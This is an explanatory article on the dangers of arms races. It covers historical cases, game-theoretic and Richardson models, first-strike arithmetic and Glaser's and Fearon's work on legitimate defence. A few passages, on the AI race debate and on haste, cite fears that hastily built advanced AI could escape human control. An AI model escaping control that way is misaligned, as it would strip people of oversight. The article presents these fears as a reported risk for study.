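# Why arms races are considered dangerous

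## What an arms race is and the objections made to it

An arms race is a competition in which two or more rivals build up weapons, or a technology that gives power, largely in response to one another. The usual examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In the past decade, officials, executives and researchers have also used the phrase for competition in artificial intelligence. Many people think arms races do harm beyond the money spent on them, and would do so even if no government wanted a war.

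When a state arms quickly while its rival does nothing, that is only a build-up, not an arms race. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, Hitler hoped in 1933 that Germany would surge ahead while Britain and France stood still. The build-up became a race when those two countries began raising their own forces in 1935 and 1936. Every military also replaces old equipment and adopts new technology, often with a particular competitor in mind, but this is ordinary upkeep rather than a build-up or a race.

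In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a test for arms races based largely on growth in military spending, which the defence analyst Paul Scharre summarises in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). The military spending of at least two states must grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of pressure between them and not for domestic reasons. The states must also be roughly equal in strength and have closely entangled foreign policies. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, to be normal. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent. A budget doubles in fourteen to eighteen years at the normal rate, but in about three years at 25 percent. Other scholars use a different threshold or none, so researchers can disagree about whether an arms race took place in a given period.

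### Why arming provokes arming

Rivals respond to each other because of what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make another state less safe and lead it to respond. For example, a government moves tanks to a border to protect it. The neighbouring government can count the tanks but cannot see their purpose, and since they could cross the border, it buys tanks of its own. Neither side meant to attack, but both now face more tanks than before. The German scholar John Herz named the dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis later worked out that it is most severe where weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence and attacking is easier than defending.

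A rival's loss of safety need not be a bad thing, though, a point that Scharre takes from the political scientist Charles Glaser. If a government is considering an attack, it should be deterred, meaning that its expected losses should be high enough to stop it from attacking. The same tanks can lead a frightened neighbour to arm and deter a greedy one that would have attacked if the border were undefended. Governments seldom know for certain which kind of neighbour they have, and much of the disagreement about arms races stems from this uncertainty.

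An arms race has a direct cost, and it can also do added harm because the rivals respond to each other. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles, and one orders 100 more for $10 billion. This direct cost covers the labour and materials for the missiles, and it would be the same if the other state did nothing. But the other state also orders 100 more. The first state loses the advantage it paid for, and the second has spent money only to restore the original ratio. If the new missiles are accurate enough to destroy missiles on the ground, each government also has a reason to fire first in a crisis, before it loses its own. These losses and the greater danger of war are the added harm. Its size depends on the weapon. If both states had put the new missiles in submarines that nobody can find, neither would gain by firing first, and they would have wasted money without making war more likely.

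### The objections

One objection to arms races is that they are wasteful, because matched spending cancels out. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts explained in Time in 2023 that two enemies can both pay for more weapons without either gaining on the other, yet whichever one stopped would lose. *Chance for Peace*, US President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to newspaper editors shortly after Stalin's death, is the best-known statement of what they give up. He said that one heavy bomber cost as much as a modern brick school in more than thirty cities, two fully equipped hospitals, or about fifty miles of concrete highway, and that a single destroyer cost as much as new homes for more than 8,000 people. A bomber that kept the peace would cost just as much, so the case against racing rests on his further remark that the best anyone could expect, if nothing changed, was "a life of perpetual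 fear and tension" in which arms drained the wealth of all peoples.

The more serious objection is that arms races cause instability. Edward Grey, British Foreign Secretary from 1905 to 1916, wrote in his memoir *Twenty-Five Years* (1925) that militarism and the armaments that went with it "made war inevitable". He argued that governments had armed to feel secure but had made everybody afraid. When one country enlarged its army and built railways to carry troops to the frontier, the next did the same, and each insisted that its own measures were only precautions.

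Fear grows more dangerous when power is shifting, because a government that leads today but expects to fall behind has a reason to fight now. According to Grey, the German military's case for war in 1914 was that Germany was at the height of its strength while Russia was still improving its army and railways, so waiting could only help Russia. Germany, he wrote, "became afraid that she would presently be afraid". Some German naval officers used the same reasoning to argue for delay, since their fleet would be stronger in two or three years. Hitler attacked Poland in 1939 after accepting that his rivals' greater resources were turning the race against him. However, he had planned wars of conquest from the start, so the race explains the war's timing better than its cause.

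First-strike advantage is the gain from attacking before the other side does. It operates over days or hours, and a mistaken belief that it exists is enough to create danger. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss the worry that advanced AI could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. Some analysts doubt that it could, because the enemy could take countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded worry might make governments quick to attack.

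Grey's testimony deserves some skepticism. He wrote it with hindsight, although History News Network dates the remark to 1914. In a letter of April 1918, included in the quotation collection *Edward Grey, 1st Viscount Grey of Fallodon*, he held that only a change in "the Prussian nature" could have prevented the war. The armaments theory also suited him because it answered critics who thought Britain should have raised a large army in time. He argued that such an army would only have brought the war on sooner. "Inevitable" is also too strong, because the Cold War arms race ended without a war between the superpowers. The claim worth debating is that arms races make war more likely.

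The objection about haste is that arms races lead militaries to test their weapons too little. Suppose two militaries are developing the same kind of system and each would prefer to test it for two years. If one suspects that the other will field its version after a year, it shortens its own tests, and the other then does the same. Both end up with less reliable systems and the same relative position. Scharre grants that militaries have strong institutional reasons to want equipment that works, and thinks that without a rival they might manage the risks of AI more or less satisfactorily. But they are also used to accidents, which caused nearly 32 percent of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020. The side that hurries also puts others at risk. A malfunctioning weapon can start a fight that nobody ordered, and Rendall and colleagues fear that a race to build AI far more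 capable than people could end with humanity losing control of it.

Scharre describes a related trap in combat, where a military that lets machines decide faster pushes its opponents to automate too, until commanders can no longer follow a battle closely enough to stop it. High-speed trading has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets in much the same way, and regulators responded with rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too fast. Those rules bind all traders, but no authority can impose a common rule on states, which would have to agree on one themselves.

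The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The copy kept by the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives an early count of 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. The letter warned that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Its main concern was that these weapons would spread. They need no rare materials, so unlike nuclear arms they would become cheap, and terrorists, dictators and warlords would eventually get them. Much of the resulting harm would fall on people whose governments had never joined the race.

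Critics also make two lesser objections, that arms races encourage secrecy and that they damage cooperation. Rivals hide what they have, so each must guess at the other's strength. Rendall and colleagues expect this to be worse with AI, because nobody can count it as they count planes or missiles, and two governments might each conclude that they would win a war. Grey thought the growth of the German fleet was a barrier to cordial relations of any kind. He later wondered whether Admiral Tirpitz, the fleet's architect, had taken British offers to limit naval spending as signs of weariness. If so, the offers may have sped up the competition.

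Neither Grey nor Eisenhower thought that his own country should simply stop arming. Grey complained to the House of Commons in March 1909 that about half the revenue of Europe's great countries went on "preparations to kill each other", but he said that if Britain gave up alone it would do no good and would live at another nation's mercy. Century Ireland's *Arms expenditure ‘may bring catastrophe’* (1914) records his warning in Manchester in February 1914 that excessive spending on arms must end in catastrophe. The Spectator (1914) highlighted his remark in the same speech that a large increase by one country stimulated the others, but a slackening by one would not necessarily bring reductions elsewhere. Eisenhower held that Soviet power had compelled the free nations to arm in self-defence.

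Defenders of military spending argue that normal defence investment is legitimate because a state with a dangerous neighbour is entitled to forces that can deter it. On this view, arming is objectionable only when it is what Glaser calls suboptimal, meaning that it leaves the state less secure than another available policy would have.

### The dispute over the phrase "AI arms race"

Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and military spending on it was far too small. The United States and China arguably met Wallace's other conditions. But Bloomberg Government had put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. That figure is now out of date, and it leaves out private companies, which were already doing most of the investing.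 Scharre excluded them because most of their investment does not go into weapons. Anyone who counts competition over any technology that gives power as an arms race may conclude that there is one. The definition matters less than it seems to, because Scharre expects the security dilemma to push militaries towards automation and hurried testing even without an arms race.

Grace makes a different objection. She accepts that people are building AI as fast as they can, but questions whether this serves even their own interests. In a classic arms race one side can get ahead and win, whereas with AI, she wrote in Time, the winner may be the advanced AI itself. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because he trusts his own footing more than Bob's. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares it to cities rushing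 to haul wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Whether AI development is an arms race matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing high risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Her argument depends on how likely hastily built AI is to escape control. If that risk is small, or if coming second would be a disaster, the incentive to hurry returns.

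It is also unclear whether both the United States and China are racing. Rendall and colleagues describe an American narrative that a race is already under way. They cite a congressional commission's call in 2024 for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches skilled people at most mental work. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the American effort towards superintelligence is so far closer to a build-up than a race, though races usually begin with a build-up.

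Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the phrase "arms race" can itself start one, because governments that hear of a race assume that their rivals are competing and begin to compete too. Scharre made a similar point in an article excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2019). He argued that, for each country, the danger of falling behind was smaller than the danger that the perception of a race would prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems. In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published a paper on the part that technology companies play in the "AI race" between the United States and China. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of the co-authors that draws largely on that paper, reports that Silicon Valley's biggest companies promote the story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor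 Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against safety regulation, calling Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Lobbying of this kind is easier to document than its effect. Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, was already talking of a possible AI arms race in 2018 when he called for more investment, and officials like him had their own reasons to worry about China.

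## Formal models of how rivals can arm and both end up worse off

Two governments can each make the better choice for themselves and still leave both countries worse off. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, usually show this with the prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, police question two suspects separately. Each confesses, hoping for a lighter sentence, but both would have done better if both had kept silent. A mathematics textbook published by Macmillan applies the game to two states, Red and Blue, which decide at the same time whether to arm. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

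| | Blue stays unarmed | Blue arms |
|---|---|---|
| Red stays unarmed | Red 3, Blue 3 | Red 1, Blue 4 |
| Red arms | Red 4, Blue 1 | Red 2, Blue 2 |

Red does better by arming, whatever Blue does. If Blue stays unarmed, Red gets 4 by arming and 3 by not arming. If Blue arms, Red gets 2 by arming and 1 by not arming. The same is true for Blue, so both arm and get 2, when each could have had 3 if neither had armed. Neither state can do better by disarming alone, since it would then get 1. Promises to stay unarmed do not help much, because a state that expects its rival to keep its promise does best by breaking its own.

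Companies can face the same problem. In an example from Econlib's *Prisoners' Dilemma*, two firms each earn $10 million a month if both charge high prices. If only one cuts its price, it earns $12 million and the other earns $7 million. Both therefore cut their prices, and each earns $9 million.

Officials reasoned like this long before the game had a name. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a railway, and Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. That was still better than letting Russia build alone, so the memorandum favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither country would build,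 which Jervis thinks strongly biased the analysis.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to be the only one armed. Jervis compares it with the Stag Hunt, based on Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. In the arms version, both states like mutual disarmament best (4) and being the only one armed second best (3). In this game, a state that trusts its rival stays unarmed. But if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to arm, it does better by arming too, provided the numbers measure the size of the gains and not just their order. Two states can therefore race out of distrust even though both would rather disarm together than gain an advantage.

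### What repetition and inspection change

Real governments make this choice every year, so they can reward restraint and punish cheating. One way is tit-for-tat, in which a state stays unarmed in the first year and then copies what its rival did the year before. If the numbers again measure real gains, a state that arms against a tit-for-tat player gets 4 instead of 3 in the first year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year in which both stay armed. Restraint is the better choice as long as the government values next year's result at least half as much as this year's. Restraint breaks down if both sides know which year will be the last, because nobody can punish cheating after that.

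Retaliation is also useless to a state that has already been conquered. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A large country with defensible borders can survive being cheated for a year and arm afterwards, but a small country that an enemy could overrun in a week has to arm in advance.

Inspection shortens the time a state can benefit from cheating. If a state can hide its weapons for five years, it gains 1 in each of those years before its rival responds. If inspectors find the weapons after one year, it gains 1 only once. Inspection also gives warning of an attack, though Jervis points out that even a perfect system cannot guarantee that a peaceful rival will stay peaceful. He also recommends splitting one large deal into many small ones. If two states agree to scrap 100 missiles each, ten at a time, neither risks falling more than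 ten missiles behind before it can check on the other. Game Theory 101's *Arms Races* notes that the stability of some arms treaties suggests states can sometimes escape the dilemma.

### Richardson's equations

In the prisoner's dilemma a state either arms or does not. To study how much rivals arm, and whether they ever stop, researchers often use a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist known for his work on the mathematics of weather. He began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as:

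dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, often measured by annual military spending, and t is time. The left side of each equation, dx/dt or dy/dt, is the speed at which a country's arms are growing or shrinking. The first country's speed depends on three terms:

- ky is its reaction to the other country's arms. The larger k is, the more strongly it responds.
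- −ax is what Richardson called fatigue. The more a country already spends, the harder it is to spend still more.
- g is grievance, meaning the hostility or ambition that would lead the country to arm even if its rival had nothing.

In the second equation, l, b and h do the same work for the other country.

Spending settles where both speeds are zero. If the two countries are identical, so that x = y, this happens when kx − ax + g = 0, or x = g/(a − k). Let a = 2 and g = 10. If neither country reacts to the other (k = 0), each settles at 10/2 = 5. If k = 1, each settles at 10/(2 − 1) = 10. With k = 1 and both countries starting at 5, each country's spending initially rises at a speed of 5 − 10 + 10 = 5. The speed falls to 2 when spending reaches 8, and to zero at 10.

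With k = 3, the reaction is stronger than the fatigue, so spending never settles. It grows at a rate of 15 when each country spends 5, 20 when each spends 10, and 30 when each spends 20. In general, spending by two countries settles only if the product of their reaction coefficients, k times l, is smaller than the product of their fatigue coefficients, a times b.

Each country would spend 5 for reasons of its own, and the race adds another 5 because each reacts to the other's spending. Since both spend the extra amount, neither gains on the other. If only one country reacted, it would settle at 7.5 while its rival stayed at 5. The further rise to 10 occurs because each country's increase prompts the other to increase again.

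More countries make runaway growth more likely. With k = 1.2, two countries' spending settles at 12.5 each. If a third country joins and each reacts just as strongly to both of the others, the total reaction is 2.4, which exceeds the fatigue of 2, so spending grows without limit. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them would be stable.

Richardson suggested that runaway growth could lead to war. Smith points out that it could also lead to bankruptcy. The equations describe how a race grows but don't represent a decision to attack, so they are more relevant to the objection about waste than to the one about war.

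### Jervis's two conditions

Richardson's equations do not explain why rivals react strongly in one period and weakly in another. Jervis argued that the strength of the reaction depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether governments can tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Suppose a state spends $100 million on forces that could attack its neighbour. If 50 cents of defence offsets each dollar of offence, the neighbour restores its safety with $50 million. The first state may respond with $25 million, and the responses soon become negligible. If it takes $1.50 to offset each dollar, the neighbour spends $150 million, the first state responds with $225 million, and the race accelerates. An advantage for offence also makes a crisis more dangerous,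 because the side that attacks first can expect a quick and easy victory. Governments then cannot wait for clear evidence of a rival's intentions before arming, since the war might be over before their factories produced any weapons.

Arms races are easier to avoid when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state that has only forts, fixed guns and a small army can protect itself but cannot invade anyone. If its neighbours can see this, they have no reason to arm in response. An aggressor has to buy weapons suited to attack, which warns other states. States that want peace can also agree to ban those weapons. At disarmament conferences between the world wars, most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

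Combining the two conditions gives four situations, which Jervis calls worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and races are likely. | A security dilemma exists, but peaceful states can often all be safe. |
| Governments can tell them apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get a warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have little reason to race. |

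Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous of these situations, largely because its leaders expected attackers to win quickly, when in fact trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis believes that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. He thinks most periods in history resembled the situation in which defence has the advantage but armies can use much the same forces to attack or defend.

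Critics doubt that anyone can classify weapons as offensive or defensive. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Egypt, for example, needed seemingly defensive anti-aircraft missiles to protect its advancing troops when it attacked Israel in 1973. Jervis accepts that many cases are unclear but insists that others are not, since a fort cannot occupy a neighbour's land. The objection is stronger when the theory is used to make predictions. Even after studying the 1973 war, analysts could not say firmly whether new anti-tank weapons had restored the advantage of defence. Jervis also concedes that his theory does not easily explain how the European powers avoided war in several crises before 1914.

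### The arithmetic of striking first

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offence and defence. No state can reliably protect its cities from them, so its safety depends on being able to retaliate. Missiles that would survive an attack therefore count as defensive. Weapons that could destroy a rival's missiles on the ground count as offensive, even if their owner wants them only for protection.

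Suppose each side has 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads for each silo because one might fail or miss. Destroying all 100 silos takes 200 warheads.

| Warheads on each missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Enemy missiles destroyed | Missiles the attacker has left | Missiles the enemy has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 0 |

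If two rivals each have 100 missiles with one warhead per missile, neither can disarm the other. An attacker that fires everything destroys half of the enemy's missiles and has none left to face the other half. With ten warheads per missile, an attacker can disarm the enemy with 20 missiles and keep 80, so each side has to fear losing everything if it waits. The two sides are equally strong in both cases, so a count of missiles would not reveal this danger.

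Strategists call this the pressure to "use them or lose them". Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) disputes this argument, but says it has given silo missiles with several warheads a bad reputation among both nuclear hawks and supporters of arms control. Arms control helped to create the problem. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, American and Soviet negotiators in the late 1960s sought to limit missiles and bombers but not warheads, which encouraged both sides to put more warheads on each missile. They would probably have done so eventually, but the talks made it happen sooner.

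The temptation to strike first also depends on what a government thinks the enemy will do. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compares the loss from striking first with the loss from waiting and risking an enemy strike. Suppose a government expects a loss of 100 if the enemy strikes first, 60 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if there is no war. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of an enemy strike is above 60 percent. If striking first would reduce its loss to 10 instead of 60, a chance above 10 percent is enough.

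Fear alone can raise the estimated chance of an attack. One government may expect an attack only because it thinks the other fears being attacked, and the other may be thinking the same. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether this could happen to two rational players who understood their predicament, with each one's fear multiplying the other's.

The example with ten warheads exaggerates how completely a first strike would disarm the enemy. If each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target and failures are independent, both warheads aimed at a missile will fail 4 percent of the time. Four missiles then survive with 40 warheads, enough to destroy many cities. Real arsenals also include weapons much harder to find than silos. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* estimated in 2019 that about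 990 to 1,500 American warheads would survive a Russian first strike, and about 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads would survive an American one, mainly because nobody could reliably locate submarines and mobile missiles. A writer for War on the Rocks argues that when each side has enough weapons that would survive, putting more warheads on fewer silo missiles no longer makes a crisis more dangerous and may make it less dangerous.

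Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, observed that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for a low limit on missiles. Suppose each missile carries one warhead, a state needs 20 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and half its missiles survive a first strike by an equal force. If each side has 100 missiles, 50 survive and deterrence holds, but if each has 30, only 15 survive and it fails. Cheating is also easier under the lower limit, since an attacker needs only 30 hidden missiles to disarm the smaller force, compared with 100 for the larger one.

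### Shifts of power and preventive war

A preventive war is one that a government fights for fear of falling behind, as Grey thought the German military wanted to do in 1914. Such wars are puzzling because war is destructive, and both sides could avoid the destruction by agreeing to the settlement they expect the fighting to produce. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon asked why states do not always find such a settlement. Part of his answer is the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it will keep today's agreement once it has the power to demand a better one.

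For example, two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to it and 30 − 10 = 20 to its rival. Both would do better by dividing the territory 65 to 35. But in five years, the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 40 percent. War will then be worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the rising state, which will accept no less than that, so the declining state can expect to keep at most 50. If the years before the shift matter little compared with those after it, the declining state does better to fight now for 60, even though the rising state would promise it 65.

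If the declining state's chance of winning had fallen only to 60 percent, it could still have hoped to keep as much as 70, and the two rivals might have reached a deal. In this example, war becomes unavoidable only when the shift in power exceeds the combined cost of fighting, which is 20.

Arms races can produce such shifts because rivals rarely build at the same pace. If one side's new weapons will be ready in three years and the other's in six, the slower side knows when it will be weakest. Powell (2006) argued that the same mechanism explains preventive wars, attacks driven by a first-strike advantage, and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia's fate at Munich in 1938. In each case, a state cannot commit to not using an advantage it will have later.

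The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to AI. The first country to develop an AI far more capable than people might outgrow the rest of the world or become able to destroy other countries' nuclear forces, after which its earlier promises would mean little. Its rivals would have a motive to attack before that happened. The cost of war weakens this motive. If war cost each state in the example 60 instead of 10, the combined cost of 120 would exceed the largest possible shift in power, which is 100 (a fall from certain victory to certain defeat). A government would therefore have reason to attack a nuclear-armed leader in AI only if it expected to escape most of the retaliation or valued what it stood to lose far more than the territory in this example.

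### What the models assume

These results all depend on the modeller's assumptions. The prisoner's dilemma leads to arming because its payoffs make arming the better choice, while under the Stag Hunt's payoffs the result depends on trust. Most models treat a state as one person with settled aims, although ministries, generals and arms manufacturers often want different things. The preventive-war example assumes that both governments know their chances of winning. Richardson assumed that countries react mechanically and with constant strength, and said his equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". None of these models covers the objection about haste, which other researchers have addressed with models of competitors cutting safety effort.

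Uncertainty about rivals can make an arms race more or less likely. A guest post published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes newer models in which states do not know each other's costs and benefits. If they can communicate and learn, they may avoid a race, but they may also copy one another into a race none of them needs. Suppose several states decide in turn whether to buy a new weapon, and each has some private evidence about whether it is worth having. The first two buy it. The third has evidence that it is useless, but assumes the other two had good reasons and buys it as well. Later states can reason the same way, even if most of them have evidence against the weapon.

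A model can show how an arms race could arise, but rivals' budgets can look the same for other reasons. In Richardson's equations, two countries in an arms race, with k = 1 and g = 10, each settle at a budget of 10. Two countries that ignore each other and arm for reasons of their own, with k = 0 and g = 20, also settle at 10.

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the model allows, and he took this as support. Smith points out that pressure from each country's own arms industry, or a response by both sides to a third country, could have produced the same growth. Richardson also noted that other wars had begun without an arms race. The equations are flexible enough to fit many explanations. A researcher can read the fatigue term as economic exhaustion, as bureaucratic inertia or as the time a country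 needs to reach its planned level of arms, and can try different measures of arms until one fits.

Smith reports that most surveys of this research have found little evidence that countries' spending over time follows stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan were one of the better cases. There was some evidence that each country's military spending responded fairly regularly to the other's from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

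## The argument that arming can be legitimate defence

A government that answers a rival's build-up usually believes it is defending its people, and sometimes it is right. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" of a state that suffers an armed attack, until the Security Council has acted. The article does not mention arming in peacetime, but a state without weapons could hardly use the right. In 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's level of arms only where that state has accepted a limit.

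Some governments want their neighbours' territory whether or not anyone threatens them, and they may attack if they expect to win with few losses. Restraint towards such a government only makes an attack easier. Britain's rearmament against Hitler in the 1930s is the usual example of a justified response. Some statistical work also finds less conflict after military spending rises. But a peaceful government may have a right to arm and still be unwise to do so, because the weapons it chooses can leave it less safe.

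### Glaser's test

Most research on arms races examines whether they lead to war. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks instead whether a build-up is a particular state's best way to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If it is, the state should arm, even if the build-up might provoke a war, because every other policy would be worse. If it is not, arming is suboptimal, and the build-up and any race that follows reduce the state's security. Glaser thinks only these suboptimal races make war unnecessarily likely.

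On this view, an arms race has no consequences of its own if a state enters it because it has no better option. People who have heart surgery die sooner, on average, than people who do not, mainly because they already had heart disease. Similarly, a state may arm against a hostile neighbour and later have to fight it. The danger came from the neighbour, and the state might have fared worse unarmed. The arming itself does harm when it is suboptimal, meaning that the state had a better option. Suboptimal arming has causes inside the state, for instance when shipbuilders or a branch of the military push for weapons that serve their own interests.

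To apply the test, a government first has to judge whether its rival is greedy or frightened. Glaser explains in *Fear Factor* (2024) that if China and Russia are greedy, the United States should strengthen its military advantages, make its resolve clear and try to weaken them economically and politically. The same measures could backfire against a frightened rival. A rival can also be both greedy and frightened, so a government can tempt it by having too few weapons or alarm it by having too many.

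The government must also consider whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether it can protect itself with weapons that do not threaten anyone else. Finally, it must consider what each side knows about the other. Two peaceful states that were certain of each other's intentions would have no reason to respond to each other's arms purchases.

Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be greedy or merely frightened, and estimates the chance of war over the next ten years as follows:

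| Policy | If the rival is greedy | If the rival is frightened | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not arm | 40% | 2% | 21% |
| Buy long-range missiles | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Build fixed defences | 10% | 3% | 6.5% |

The missiles roughly halve the risk compared with doing nothing. Buying them is still suboptimal, because fixed defences would reduce the risk further. If the country's geography ruled out fixed defences, the missiles would be the best choice as long as the government put the chance of a greedy rival above 25 percent. Whether the purchase passes the test therefore depends on a guess about the rival's motives and on what else the government could have done.

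Glaser applied this test to the German navy and army before the First World War, the Japanese and American navies between the wars, and the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. Thomas Pankratz, who reviewed the article for the Austrian Ministry of Defence, reports that Glaser judged nearly all of these build-ups to have failed the test because they went against the states' own security interests. Pankratz found the argument coherent but doubted that these cases could guide policy today, since they involve great powers of similar strength. He thought small and medium-sized states could not learn from the analysis how to approach an arms race. Historians also know things about a rival's intentions that the government of the time had to guess.

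### Rational states that still pay

A harder test of Glaser's claim is a model in which both states make the best choice open to them. Fearon (2011) built such a model in *Arming and Arms Races* because he found that earlier ones left out essential features. In Richardson's model, countries react without choosing, and in the prisoner's dilemma, players never get to use their weapons. In Fearon's model, each state repeatedly decides whether to build one more unit of arms and then, after seeing what its rival has built, whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and a state that loses a war disappears.

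Suppose an attacker needs one and a half times as many arms as the defender to win. If each state has two units and only one of them builds a third, it has an advantage of 3 to 2 and can conquer its rival. If each has three units, building a fourth gives an advantage of only 4 to 3, which is not enough. Two equal states that start with nothing therefore build three units each and stop. The easier it is to attack, the longer they have to build:

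| Advantage an attacker needs | Units each state builds before stopping |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 |

This supports the argument that arming can be legitimate defence, because the build-up does not itself make war more likely between these two states, and a state that failed to keep up would be attacked or forced into concessions. But both have paid for three units of arms and are no safer than if neither could arm or attack. Both would be better off if they could bind themselves to a lower level of arms.

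They cannot do this by threat of resuming the race alone, since a conquered state cannot carry out the threat. So no agreement below the safe level is self-enforcing. Agreements can still help states that already have more arms than they need. In one of Fearon's examples, each state has four units and a change in technology makes three enough. If either cut its forces alone, the other would attack, but they could safely cut together and save on upkeep. Better monitoring could also lower the safe level by shortening the time in which a state can build unnoticed.

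The expense of an arms race can also cause a war before the race begins. Suppose unarmed peace is worth 100 to each state. The winner of a war gets territory worth 180 after the damage and the loser gets nothing, so an even chance of winning is worth 90. If reaching the safe level of arms costs each state 6, armed peace is worth 94, which is better than war, so they arm. If it costs 15, armed peace is worth only 85, so they fight at once, although both would prefer unarmed peace. A study that looked only at wars that followed long build-ups would miss this one.

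Fearon also considered a greedy state facing one that wants only to be safe. The peaceful state wants to build arms if the greedy one might attack, but the greedy one has little reason to build if it expects its rival to keep up, so each has to guess what the other will do. In his five numerical examples, the race ended peacefully at the first step in 97 to 99 percent of cases, with the peaceful state armed and the greedy one not. The overall chance of war was between 0.2 and 1.5 percent. But if both states built in the first round, the chance that war would follow rose to between 2 and 46 percent. Fearon chose these values for illustration, so the examples show how a race could become more dangerous as it proceeds but don't measure how often this happens.

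Fearon's later model, in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), lets arms influence disputes short of war as well as war itself. In this model, arming for deterrence can force a rival to arm more, even if neither state misunderstands the other. Suppose a state has an income of 100 and could expect 85 from attacking its rival. If it spends 10 on arms, peace leaves it with 90, so it has no reason to attack. If it spends 20, peace leaves it with 80, so war becomes the better choice. The rival must then arm more to make an attack less attractive. But this reduces what the rival gets from peace, and the first state may have to arm more in response.

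Glaser's advice to a single government is still sound after these results. If it cannot change its rival's behaviour and every alternative is worse, it should arm, and it deserves no blame for doing so. But the race can still do added harm. Each of Fearon's states makes its best choice, yet much of what it buys only offsets the other's arms, and an enforceable agreement would save both of them that money.

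Glaser could answer that no such agreement is available, so the waste results from the states' situation. That is a fair reply if nobody could verify or enforce a limit. But if inspectors could, a government that raced without seeking an agreement would be neglecting a better policy, and its arming would be suboptimal by his own test.

The balance between attack and defence is also harder to use in such a test than Jervis's work suggests. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager et al., 2024) extends Fearon's later model and finds that, under certain conditions, states' welfare first falls and then rises as attack gains a greater advantage. Similarly, in one of Fearon's earlier examples, making attack easier slightly lowered the chance of war, because a peaceful state that feels well protected is more willing to risk not arming. A government that assumes defensive technology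 always makes peace safer could therefore reach the wrong answer.

### How an outsider might tell defence from racing

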